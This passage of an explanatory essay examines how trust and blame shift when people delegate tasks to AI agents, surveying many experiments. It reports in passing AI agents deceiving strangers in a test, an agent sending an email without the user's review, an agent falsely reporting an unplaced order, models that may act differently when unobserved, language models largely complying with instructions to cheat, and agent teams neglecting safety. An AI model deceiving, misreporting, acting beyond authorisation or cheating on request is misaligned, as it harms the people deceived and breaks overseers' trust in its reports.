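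Such a measure can show a company that its human supervisors have little real influence, which would help someone in Mara's position as "accountable owner". But she could also lower her measured responsibility by neglecting her job. If she approves every order without reading it, her approvals contribute nothing to the outcome, so her share of the causal responsibility is 0, even though many people would blame her for not reading the orders. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula avoids this mistake because it depends on what she could have done. As long as she could have confirmed the orders for $20 each, her blameworthiness is 0.032, however little she contributed.

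## How do trust and responsibility change as people and agents interact?

When Mara installed her purchasing agent, it had no track record, so she had to guess how well it would order vaccine. Every order since has given her a reason to revise that guess. Good outcomes usually encourage people to keep delegating, which gives them more outcomes to learn from, while a bad outcome can make them take the task back. Outcomes also affect what Mara is responsible for, because blame usually requires that she could have foreseen the harm, and she learns from experience what can go wrong.

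### Five orders

Suppose Mara starts out thinking that the agent has a 90% chance of getting an order to the clinic on time. She holds this opinion about as firmly as if she had already watched ten orders and seen nine succeed. A simple way to update her estimate is to add each real order to these ten imaginary ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, write the change after order t as

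(f − m) / (n + t)

Here f is 1 if the order succeeded and 0 if it failed, m is her estimate just before the order, and n = 10 is the number of imaginary orders. Suppose only the fourth of her first five orders fails. The last column is for someone whose estimate moves only half as far as the formula requires.

| Order | Outcome | Mara's estimate afterwards | Her estimate if she moves half as far |
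|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | On time | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| 2 | On time | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| 3 | On time | 0.923 | 0.912 |
| 4 | Failed | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| 5 | On time | 0.867 | 0.883 |

Taddeo's success ratio, which doesn't include imaginary orders, would have been 1 after three orders and dropped to 0.75 after the fourth. Mara's estimate falls less, but the failure still lowers it about ten times as much as the previous success raised it. Her reaction is reasonable because she already expected each order to succeed, so she learns little from another success and a lot from a failure.

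If Mara wants a delegate that succeeds more often than her own 92%, the agent qualifies after the third order but not after the fourth. It would then need eleven successes in a row, starting with the fifth order, to bring her estimate back to 92%. But if she responds to the failure by ordering by hand again, she will get no new evidence about the agent, and her low estimate will persist whether or not it is correct.

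A failure lowers Mara's estimate much less when the record is long. If she starts from the same opinion and then sees 190 of 200 orders succeed, her estimate is about 0.948, and one more failure lowers it only to 0.943.

Like a success ratio, the formula treats all failures alike. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, think this is a mistake. They reject the idea that success always increases trust and failure always decreases it, which they argue follows from treating trust as just a number. The trustor first has to interpret the outcome. If a flood delayed the fourth order, Mara has learned something about the road but nothing about the agent. If the agent forgot to order and a supplier's mistake filled the fridge anyway, she should trust the agent less despite the good outcome.

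Mara could keep separate estimates for deliveries, for whether the agent places its orders, and for whether its reports are true, and update each from the relevant outcomes. That would solve the problem the flood raised, but she would still have to decide which estimate a failure belongs to, and she can't use the formula to decide that.

### What people do with experience

Biswas and colleagues tested how closely people follow the formula. They asked 240 American adults to do ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. For each one, participants could answer themselves or let a simulated AI system answer. The system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, though nobody told the participants this. After every question, they saw the correct answer and estimated the system's chance of getting the next one right.

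To measure how firmly each participant held her opinion, Biswas and colleagues also asked her before each task what she would think if the system's next answer turned out to be right or wrong. When the answers came in, participants changed their minds in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. People who respond this way are slow to trust a good agent and slow to stop trusting a bad one.

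By contrast, earlier studies of "algorithm aversion", which Biswas and colleagues cite, found that a few visible errors made people lose trust sharply, by more than the formula would justify. It isn't clear why the results differ. Perhaps people overreact mainly to errors that alarm them, and a wrong answer about a picture is too trivial to alarm anyone.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who rated the system ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, since skill at one task can be weak evidence of skill at another when the same system does both. But the carry-over would be dangerous if a year of good vaccine orders led Mara to let the agent draw up the nurses'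 rota without checking it.

Trust changed much more from task to task in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026). Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. After the agent found a payment deadline in a folder of documents, their average trust rating was 3.90 out of 5. The rating fell to 3.10 after the agent emailed a professor without first showing the students a draft (the email actually went to a test account). It rose to 3.95 after the next task, in which the agent compared three internship offers.

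The email was also the only task for which most students strongly wanted the agent to ask before acting. They rated this wish 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.85 or less for every other task. Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which means regretting that the agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the work well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused first. An agent can therefore lose someone's trust by doing exactly what she asked, if she assumed it would check with her before doing anything she couldn't undo.

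This explanation calls for caution. The students rated the email as the agent's least successful work, at 3.70 out of 5 compared with at least 4.30 for the rest, so some of them may simply have disliked the result. The students also all did the tasks in the same order. The quick recovery doesn't show that the agent had repaired their trust, because the agent did nothing to make up for the email. It only made a recommendation in the next task, which students could ignore.

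More experience doesn't always help people judge a system, either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK saw 15 AI predictions about whether a mark on the skin was cancerous. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. The participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers had expected trust to match the system's accuracy more closely as people saw more cases, but found no evidence that it did.

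The most likely reason is that only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Participants saw more of the system's predictions without finding out which ones were wrong, as Mara would if she read the agent's stock reports every week but never opened the fridge. The study is also weak evidence about learning in general, because it lasted only about half an hour and Ventura and colleagues couldn't get a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed from case to case.

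### Narrowing the agent's freedom

When the fourth order fails, Mara can let the agent keep ordering with less freedom, rather than leave it as it is or get rid of it. Changing how much freedom an agent has as the situation changes is called adjustable autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argue that a delegator does this because of a "crisis of trust".

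They describe several kinds of freedom that Mara can adjust. She can make the task less open by replacing "keep at least 200 doses in stock" with "order 100 doses every Monday". She can decide whether the agent may reopen the terms of the task, for instance by proposing a different supplier. She can also control the work more closely by having a nurse count the boxes every day instead of every month.

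A delegator can also leave the timing of an action open. In their earlier work on levels of delegation, Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss commands of the form "if it is the case, then do x", where the delegate has to decide whether the case has arisen. "Order more if we seem to be running low" is one example. If Mara suspects that the agent misjudges what counts as low, she can change only that part of the instruction, telling it to order whenever the count falls below 250.

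Either party can make the adjustment in either direction. A delegate that disagrees with the delegator about how far she should trust it may take on more than she gave it, or less. For example, the agent might calculate that its orders usually fail in holiday weeks and hand those orders back to Mara. *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) describes an experiment designed to show the value of this self-knowledge. The robot learned how far to trust its own ability to perceive and understand its user, with the aim of keeping the user satisfied even as that ability got worse.

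Narrowing the task solves the problem of the missing evidence, because the agent keeps placing orders and Mara keeps learning about it. Close checks help her learn faster, because she finds failures she would otherwise have missed. But she is now learning about an easier task. Eleven perfect Monday orders show that the agent can order 100 doses when told to, but not that it can work out how many doses the clinic needs. To find that out, she has to give it back some freedom while she is still checking.

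### Each known failure makes the next one easier to foresee

The failed order also changes what others can fairly expect of Mara. Suppose the supplier offers to hold a reserve crate for her for $80 an order, which would prevent any shortage. After three good orders, she puts the chance of a failure at 7.7%. A shortage does $900 of harm, so the crate would save the clinic about $69 an order on average, and she can reasonably decline. After the fourth order fails, she should put the chance at 14.3%, which raises the expected saving to about $129. Under Learned Hand's rule, she would now be negligent if she turned down the crate and did nothing else.

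The agent may be just as good as it was the week before, but Mara has new evidence about it, so she should trust it less and must take more care. If she carries on as before and the agent fails again, she will be more to blame for the second shortage than for the first.

A responsibility gap can therefore close with use. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the first time a learning machine failed in a completely new way, but its users and makers can hardly say that by the tenth time. When the UK AI Security Institute's test agents deceived strangers in July 2026, the institute could say that the extent of the behaviour surprised it. Another organisation that ran the same test today, with the same open internet connection and no monitoring, would have much less of an excuse.

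A good record has the opposite effect, up to a point. If the agent fails once after 200 successes, Mara can say that she had every reason to rely on it. But the knowledge condition concerns both how probable a failure was and whether she knew that this kind of failure could happen at all. Suppose the fourth order failed because the agent reported an order it had never placed. A long run of good orders can restore her estimate to 0.92, and her trust may recover too, but she still knows that the agent can make a false report. If it makes another, she can say that it was unlikely, but she can't say that the possibility had never occurred to her.

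Even if most people update only half as far as they should, that is a poor excuse for Mara, a manager who had months to think and could have kept a tally on paper. It is a fair excuse for someone who has just seen one surprising failure, because we usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and reasonable people seem to learn slowly.

Mara can also learn from failures in other clinics. The agent's maker may hear about all of them, so it often meets the knowledge condition first. If the maker warns its customers about a fault, they become more responsible for guarding against it, but the maker remains as responsible as before.

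### A new version of the agent

All this assumes that the agent that fails in June is the same one that succeeded in January. An update can change how it behaves overnight, and then Mara can learn less from the old orders about how it will handle the next order. She can probably still learn something, since a new version usually has a lot in common with the old one.

She could allow for this by counting each old order as a fraction of an order. Suppose her estimate is 0.948, based on 210 orders, including the ten imaginary ones. After an update, she counts each of them as a tenth of an order, so her estimate stays the same but is now based on the equivalent of only 21 orders. If the next order fails, her estimate drops to about 0.905, compared with 0.943 without the discount. The tenth is a guess, and she could make a better one if the maker explained what it had changed.

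An update doesn't reset Mara's responsibility, because it gives her a reason to check the next few orders. Her good experiences with the agent become somewhat weaker evidence that it will work well. Her bad experiences also go out of date, since the maker may have fixed the false reports, but she should expect them to continue until she has some evidence of a fix. She can still use those experiences to decide what to check.

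### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

So far Mara has only been finding out how trustworthy her agent is. Among people, trusting someone can also change how trustworthy they are. In *Trust Dynamics*, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that trust can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A new deputy may work harder because the head teacher relies on her, while a lazy one may relax once he knows nobody is checking.

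In 1960, the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh gave the name "therapeutic trust" to relying on someone partly to make them more trustworthy. For example, a shopkeeper might leave a young assistant alone with the till even though he has stolen before. She may not be at all sure that the money will be there when she gets back, but she hopes that treating him as honest will give him a reason to be honest. He may leave the money alone because he doesn't want to let her down.

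The philosopher Victoria McGeer argued in 2008 that hope is what makes this kind of trust reasonable. The assistant sees a better version of himself in the shopkeeper's hope, and may want to live up to it. McGeer has a similar view of blame. She thinks that to blame someone is to treat him as able to understand a complaint and respond to it, and that people acquire and keep this ability partly because others expect it of them. She compares such attitudes to scaffolding, which holds up something that can't yet stand alone.

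If this is right, it can make sense to hold someone responsible a little before they are fully responsible, as parents often do with children. That would weaken the argument that it can't be fitting to trust machines because only morally responsible agents can fittingly be held responsible. Perhaps we should hold artificial agents responsible now, in the hope that they will become responsible.

A program doesn't seem able to feel responsible. The shop assistant leaves the till alone because he would be ashamed to disappoint the shopkeeper. If Mara writes "I'm trusting you with this" to her agent, the sentence may well change what it does, but so might "check the quantity twice", and neither gives us reason to think the agent wants to deserve her trust. If it fails and she tells it off, her anger may have no effect on it next week unless its maker uses her complaint to train it.

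A defender of the idea could say that McGeer's account is about what blame does, so if complaints lead an agent to explain itself and do better, they have the same function as they do with a child. But parents hope the child will eventually keep to the standard when nobody is around to complain. To know whether an agent does that, we would have to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, which is difficult with models that can recognise a test.

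Therapeutic trust is also risky, and while the shopkeeper risks her own money, Mara would be risking her patients' vaccine. Even if her trust had a small chance of improving the agent, she would need a much better reason to take that risk.

### A safety lead among agents

Giving an agent responsibility for a task is different from blaming it, and there is some evidence that giving agents responsibility makes them behave better. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders all running on the same model. They repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

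In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In another job, they had to write a program that recommends popular news articles while leaving out misinformation, which was difficult because the false articles were often the popular ones.

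Teams usually made less safe choices than single agents did. On the sepsis job, the difference was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, whose teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than it did alone. On the news job, the same model had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. Someone who knew how a model behaved alone, or how a team of its copies did one job, could have been badly wrong about how a team would do the next job.

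The transcripts suggest that the teams suffered from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders tended to stick to their own part of the program. Compared with single agents, teams tested the whole program less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways of preventing this. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and was allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document describing what a safe program had to do. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For sepsis, this is the increase in the share of cases caught, and for news, the increase in the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

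| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead helped a great deal on the sepsis program but made almost no difference on the news program, where the 1.5-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable arrangement. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and should fix any problem it saw in any part of the program, didn't reliably bring teams up to the level of single agents. So permission to fix other agents' work can't explain the lead's success on the sepsis program. It seems to matter that one particular agent is responsible for watching over the whole program.

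A statistical analysis supports this for sepsis. About three quarters of the lead's improvement disappears once the analysis accounts for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The researchers observed these three behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the analysis doesn't prove that they caused the improvement. They also studied only Claude models. The safer sepsis programs treated more patients, which cost more, so a hospital short of money might not prefer the lead's version.

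The manager gave the lead task responsibility, but nobody praised or blamed the lead for the result, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it internalized the role. The same model neglected the problem when it worked as an ordinary coder. The way the work was divided made the teams more trustworthy on the sepsis job without making the model itself more trustworthy.

If Mara's purchasing agent leaves deliveries to the booking program, and the booking program leaves them to the courier, perhaps none of them checks that the vaccine stays cold. She could make the purchasing agent responsible for that and let it cancel a booking if the courier has no refrigerated van, but she would still have to check that the arrangement worked. As more managers learn that teams of agents neglect problems that no agent is responsible for, it will become harder for managers to say they couldn't have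 foreseen the failure.

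## What do experiments show about trust and blame when machines act for people?

Suppose a nurse and an artificial purchasing agent are equally good at ordering vaccine. If trusting someone with a task includes being ready to hold them responsible for it, as Holton thought, then people who trust the two equally should also blame them equally for an empty fridge. Psychologists and economists have asked people about both trust and blame, and the answers often don't match.

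### Equal trust, unequal responsibility

Kneer and Loi (2025), in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, test whether people trust AI too much or too little by comparing their trust in an AI with their trust in a human expert who has the same abilities. Without that comparison, low trust in an AI might reflect a belief that it is worse at the job. Their experiments had 1,276 participants in total and covered five areas in which people use AI. About half the participants trusted the human and the AI equally, though the results varied considerably between areas. When something went wrong, participants held human agents more responsible than AI agents, but they blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans.

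On average, people's trust in machines is closer to their trust in humans than we would expect if trust were strictly linked to responsibility. A defender of the link could reply that these participants merely expected the AI to perform well, which is reliance rather than trust. The defender could also object that Kneer and Loi assume only ability matters when they treat equal trust in equally able agents as the correct, calibrated response. On Hawley's account, someone who trusted the nurse more because she had made a commitment wouldn't be making a mistake.

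An earlier experiment separated two kinds of trust. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, put 428 people in a simulation as drone operators. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others had to shoot down a drone carrying a bomb, knowing that the wreck might kill people on the ground. In each case they had 30 seconds to choose between options such as an 83% chance of saving 34 people and a 51% chance of saving 87. Every participant worked with a human expert for four decisions and with an AI for another four, and the two gave advice of the same quality. These were the average ratings, where a higher number means more trust or more responsibility:

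| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Moral responsibility for the harm (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |

Participants thought the AI was more capable than the human, but less morally trustworthy and less responsible. Their behavior followed their trust in its ability. By the fourth decision, they rejected the AI's choice 38% of the time and the human's 43%. So people can, it seems, rely on a machine and trust its competence without thinking it can be held responsible for anything. Moral trust may be more closely tied to responsibility, since the AI scored lower on both. But these are averages, and they don't show that the people who trusted the AI morally were the ones who held it responsible.

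The questionnaire also let participants answer that a description didn't fit. For a typical moral term, such as "sincere", about 121 people chose this answer for the AI and 45 chose it for the human. Some participants apparently agreed with Metzinger that it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is trustworthy. The average of 4.46 leaves out these answers, so it covers only people who thought the question made sense.

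Participants gave the AI's programmer a responsibility rating of 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility shifts from the AI to its programmer and seller. That may be right, but the researchers asked about a programmer and a seller only when the expert was an AI. If they had also asked about whoever trained the human expert, participants might have given that person some responsibility too.

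People can hold a machine partly responsible even when it doesn't make the decision. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on a study, led by the philosopher Louis Longin, of AI assistants that only give a human user information, such as driving aids. Participants divided responsibility between the user and the assistant, but not between the user and an instrument without AI.

Kneer and Loi take their results to mean that ordinary people perceive no responsibility gap. When a machine does harm, people hold somebody responsible, often the supervisor. Kneer and Loi think a retribution gap is still a real possibility.

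### Does using a machine lower or raise the delegator's blame?

If people blame supervisors more for an AI's mistakes than for a person's, Mara should expect more anger if a program misses an order than if a nurse does. But a 2019 experiment at a German university found that handing a task to a machine can protect the person who delegates it from blame.

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl had 149 people solve ten logic puzzles each. Participants then chose to let either their own answers or a delegate's determine whether somebody else received a bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and a program for others. The program made as many mistakes as the participants did, and participants saw a chart of the delegate's performance before choosing.

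Participants also said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who controlled their own bonus, up to €4 either way. They gave an amount for each possible case before knowing which one applied. The table shows the average amounts they added after a failure.

| Available delegate | She failed by herself | She delegated and the delegate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | €0.73 | €0.83 |
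| A program | €0.85 | €1.30 |

People whose program failed got about 44 cents more than people who failed by themselves. When a human delegate failed, the difference was only 10 cents and could easily be due to chance. After a success, delegating made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that delegators can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The 44-cent difference barely passes the usual statistical test (p = 0.041), and one difference passing the test while another fails doesn't show that the two differ from each other. Participants also didn't seem to expect any protection. The share who delegated was 56% among those who could use the program and 46% among those who could use a human delegate, a difference that could also be due to chance. The people most likely to delegate had a good reason to, since they thought they had made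 many mistakes.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite effect. In four studies with 296 to 602 people each, participants read about a two-member bank team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't make clear which member was at fault. One member was human, and the other was a second human or an AI. Participants rated the first human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI.

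People did this even when they had to imagine being the human, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because an AI seems less autonomous, since it works within limits that people set. Their statistical analysis supports this explanation but not the rival idea that people excuse AI because they think it lacks a mind. They didn't register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but all four studies found effects in the same direction.

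In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who gave an AI a harmless goal, which the AI achieved by illegal means. They blamed the AI more than the person, saw it as more of a cause of the outcome, and thought it was better able to foresee that outcome.

The four studies make different comparisons:

| Study | Whose blame? | Compared with | Result |
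|---|---|---|---|
| *Hiding Behind Machines* | Someone whose program failed | Someone who failed by herself | Less |
| Kneer and Loi | An AI's supervisor | A human's supervisor | More |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human whose teammate is an AI | A human whose teammate is human | More |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* | A person who set a harmless goal | The AI that chose illegal means | Less |

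Some of the conflict disappears when we look at the third column. Mara could get less blame for her agent's missed order than for forgetting to order herself, but more than for a nurse's missed order. In the bank stories, nobody knew who had made the mistake, so participants had to guess, and they guessed it was the human. They didn't have to guess when the story said that the AI had chosen to break the law.

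That can't be the whole explanation, because in the German experiment people whose program failed also did better than people whose human delegate failed (€1.30 to €0.83). These amounts come from separate groups of about 75 people and vary widely, so the difference may mean little. Another possible reason for it is that the delegators couldn't check or correct the program's answers. If they chose a program about as good as themselves and it failed, they had done nothing wrong. But a supervisor has to keep watching the delegate, so people can blame her if she doesn't. If this explanation is right, Mara shouldn't count on leniency, because she is in the supervisor's position. Researchers could test it by repeating the puzzle experiment with delegators who can check the program's work.

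### Delegating to be rid of a decision

People might want to hand a hard choice to a machine even if nobody would blame them for making it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. If the participant stepped in, $7 would instead buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could also leave the choice to a delegate, without learning the result. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

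In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and about 7% when it was another participant. The second experiment used much larger samples from Germany and the United States and added a version in which no money would go to anyone. Participants delegated at these rates:

| | To an AI | To another person |
|---|---|---|
| The donation was real | 29.7% | 15.9% |
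| The donation was hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

When the choice mattered, people became more willing to leave it to an AI and less willing to leave it to a person. This is surprising because many earlier studies found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. But most of those studies asked about imaginary decisions or other people's, and someone who has to make the decision herself can see an advantage in avoiding it.

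Those who delegated rated their own responsibility about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and the gap was larger if they had delegated to an AI. Delegating may not have caused this difference, since people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

The most important result for trust is that participants rated AI more highly when they could delegate to it. After choosing, everyone rated how well an AI could make moral decisions like this one. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average was 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think that some participants wanted to avoid the decision and talked themselves into believing that the AI would make it well. Clifford's shipowner similarly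 talked himself into believing that his ship was safe.

If so, the relation between trust and responsibility can run in an unexpected direction. We have mostly assumed that a delegator first judges how trustworthy an agent is, then delegates, and is then more or less responsible for the result. These participants may have started from a wish not to be responsible and ended up trusting the AI. They also had no evidence to go on, because the researchers had told them nothing about how it worked. (It was a neural network that imitated the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.)

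The effect is small, though, and a more innocent explanation may be that people assume researchers would let only a reasonably good AI spend real money. The reasons delegators gave in the first experiment fit either explanation. Of those who chose the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who chose a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. People who delegate to an AI may care more about the quality of the decision, or they may find that an AI gives them a more respectable excuse.

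Unlike in that experiment, participants in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* had something to gain for themselves. Each divided $10 between herself and a stranger. She could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less. In a control group, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program to isolate the effect of a delegate that seems able to bear responsibility.

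Participants who cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, which counts against the explanation that people who used it were meaner because selfish people chose to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that people who care more about others find it more painful to break a norm, so they have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Participants who thought the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Holding the AI responsible is hard to justify, because passing on a payment code isn't much of a moral decision, and using a chatbot to do it doesn't make someone who keeps $9 any less responsible.

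These participants seem to have wanted to share responsibility with ChatGPT, which didn't require trusting it to divide money wisely. They apparently felt able to do so, even though observers in other studies assigned machines little responsibility. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian that may explain the difference. It found that people judging decisions made jointly with an AI hold the AI more responsible when the wrongdoing is their own than when it is someone else's.

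The bank studies seem to contradict this, since people accepted *more* responsibility when they imagined working with an AI. But the mistake was imaginary and they had gained nothing from it, which probably made it easier to be honest about responsibility than it is for someone who has just kept most of $10.

### Rules, examples and goals

Vague instructions can also make it easier for a delegator to do wrong. Suppose Mara wants to cheat an insurer. She could tell her agent to bill every dose twice, but then she would have to put the fraud into words. She could instead tell it to bring in as much insurance money as possible, and not ask how it does so.

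Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested the effect of such instructions with a game of dice. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so that reporting a six was worth six cents whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, choose a set of examples for the program to learn from, or turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants, who had to use the method the researchers gave them. The second had 801, who could also choose to report for themselves. The two gave nearly the same results:

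| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, using rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, using examples | about 50% |
| Through a program, using a goal | about 15% |

The last figure makes participants look somewhat more dishonest than they were. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who left it near the middle was counted as cheating partially. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

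These methods range from closed delegation (the rules) to open delegation (the goal). Delegators often leave a task open because they don't know enough to specify it, but participants in the dice game did know enough, since the correct report was always the number on the die. Setting a goal let them get the money without having to say "report a six".

People who train a program by example would have a poor excuse if they said they couldn't foresee its cheating. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. A person who can predict the cheating meets the knowledge condition for blame, whether or not she wrote a rule for it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan said that participants were aware of their moral responsibility and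 that delegating to AI made it easier to ignore. The awareness is plausible, but the experiments are better evidence of what people did than of how they felt. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules, and they didn't clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human. In a fourth study, participants declared income on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a human to declare 85%.

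The delegates' behaviour differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human delegates fully complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing lost them money. The four language models complied about 95% of the time in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's instruction explicitly forbidding misreporting. In the dice game, a general reminder about fairness worked well only on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models.

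These results are a problem for measures of trustworthiness based on success. Taddeo's ratio gives a nearly perfect score to a model that always does as the delegator asks, and a poor one to a person who refuses to cheat the Red Cross. In an additional study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a delegate based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest delegates and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. The delegator may be right to rely on such a machine to make her money, but the people she is cheating would be better off if it were less obedient.

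Delegation can also make people behave better. In a collective risk game, members of a group decide how much of their own money to put into a common fund, and they risk losing the rest if the fund falls short of a target. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted more for the good of the group when they delegated to artificial agents. One possible reason is that an agent follows a fixed plan, whereas a person who plans to be generous may lose patience when others give less. Another is that everyone in this game benefits if the group succeeds, while in the dice game honesty only costs the participant money.

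### People who watch over machines

Laws and company policies often try to keep someone responsible by having a person oversee the machine. They commonly distinguish three arrangements. A person is "in the loop" if the system can't act without her approval, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but she can step in, and "out of the loop" if she has no control once it is running.

For *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 260 people each read one of three versions of a story in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. The nurse operating the system was in, on or out of the loop, depending on the version. Participants rated the responsibility of the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system, the board that had commissioned it, and the AI. The AI's rating was about the same in every version. The ratings of the three human parties barely differed between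 the versions with the nurse in and on the loop, but they changed when she was out of it, and the nurse's rating changed the most.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that being in or on the loop made little difference to trust or responsibility. Participants may care only whether the nurse could have stopped the error, which she could in both positions. But a nurse in the loop approves each decision, which keeps her attention on the patient, while a nurse on the loop steps in only when necessary and has to notice that something is wrong. It may therefore be unfair to blame them equally.

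In a second experiment, with 520 people, the researchers also varied whether the system met the two conditions for meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. When the system didn't meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible. This supports the idea that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to divide. It also suggests that evidence of a bad design may not clear people in the moral crumple zone.

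People who oversee machines also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen showed six actions, but for some participants a support system had greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could always reject every action but rarely did.

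People overseeing a drone with only one action left to choose felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to what happened, which is close to the knowledge and control conditions. But people with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Only the people with a single option made better decisions than the rest, because the system always left a safe action available in the first nine rounds.

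The last round complicates this result. Faas and colleagues had arranged for the drone to crash whatever anyone did, so that every participant would experience a failure. Participants with six options therefore had no more control over the crash than participants with one. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, none of them would be blameworthy for it, since no alternative would have lowered the chance of a crash. They felt responsible because they had a choice that seemed to matter. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by giving overseers "pseudo-choices". If Mara had to click either "approve" or "approve with comment" on every order, she might feel responsible for orders she had no power to stop.

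An overseer who can't pass on her responsibility may trust a machine too little. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments published since 2020 and finds that people neither reject nor defer to AI across the board. In one study he discusses, by Allen and Choudhury, experienced workers were more reluctant to use an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable if it was wrong. In another, by Ivanova-Stenzel, people made too little use of delegates, human or AI, that were clearly better than themselves, seemingly because they were unwilling to give up control to anyone.

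People may therefore use a machine too much if they expect some of the blame to fall on it, and too little if they expect to answer for its mistakes without being able to control it. Irlenbusch recommends giving authority and responsibility to the same person. For Mara, this would mean that the director lets her stop the agent if he is going to hold her responsible for its orders.

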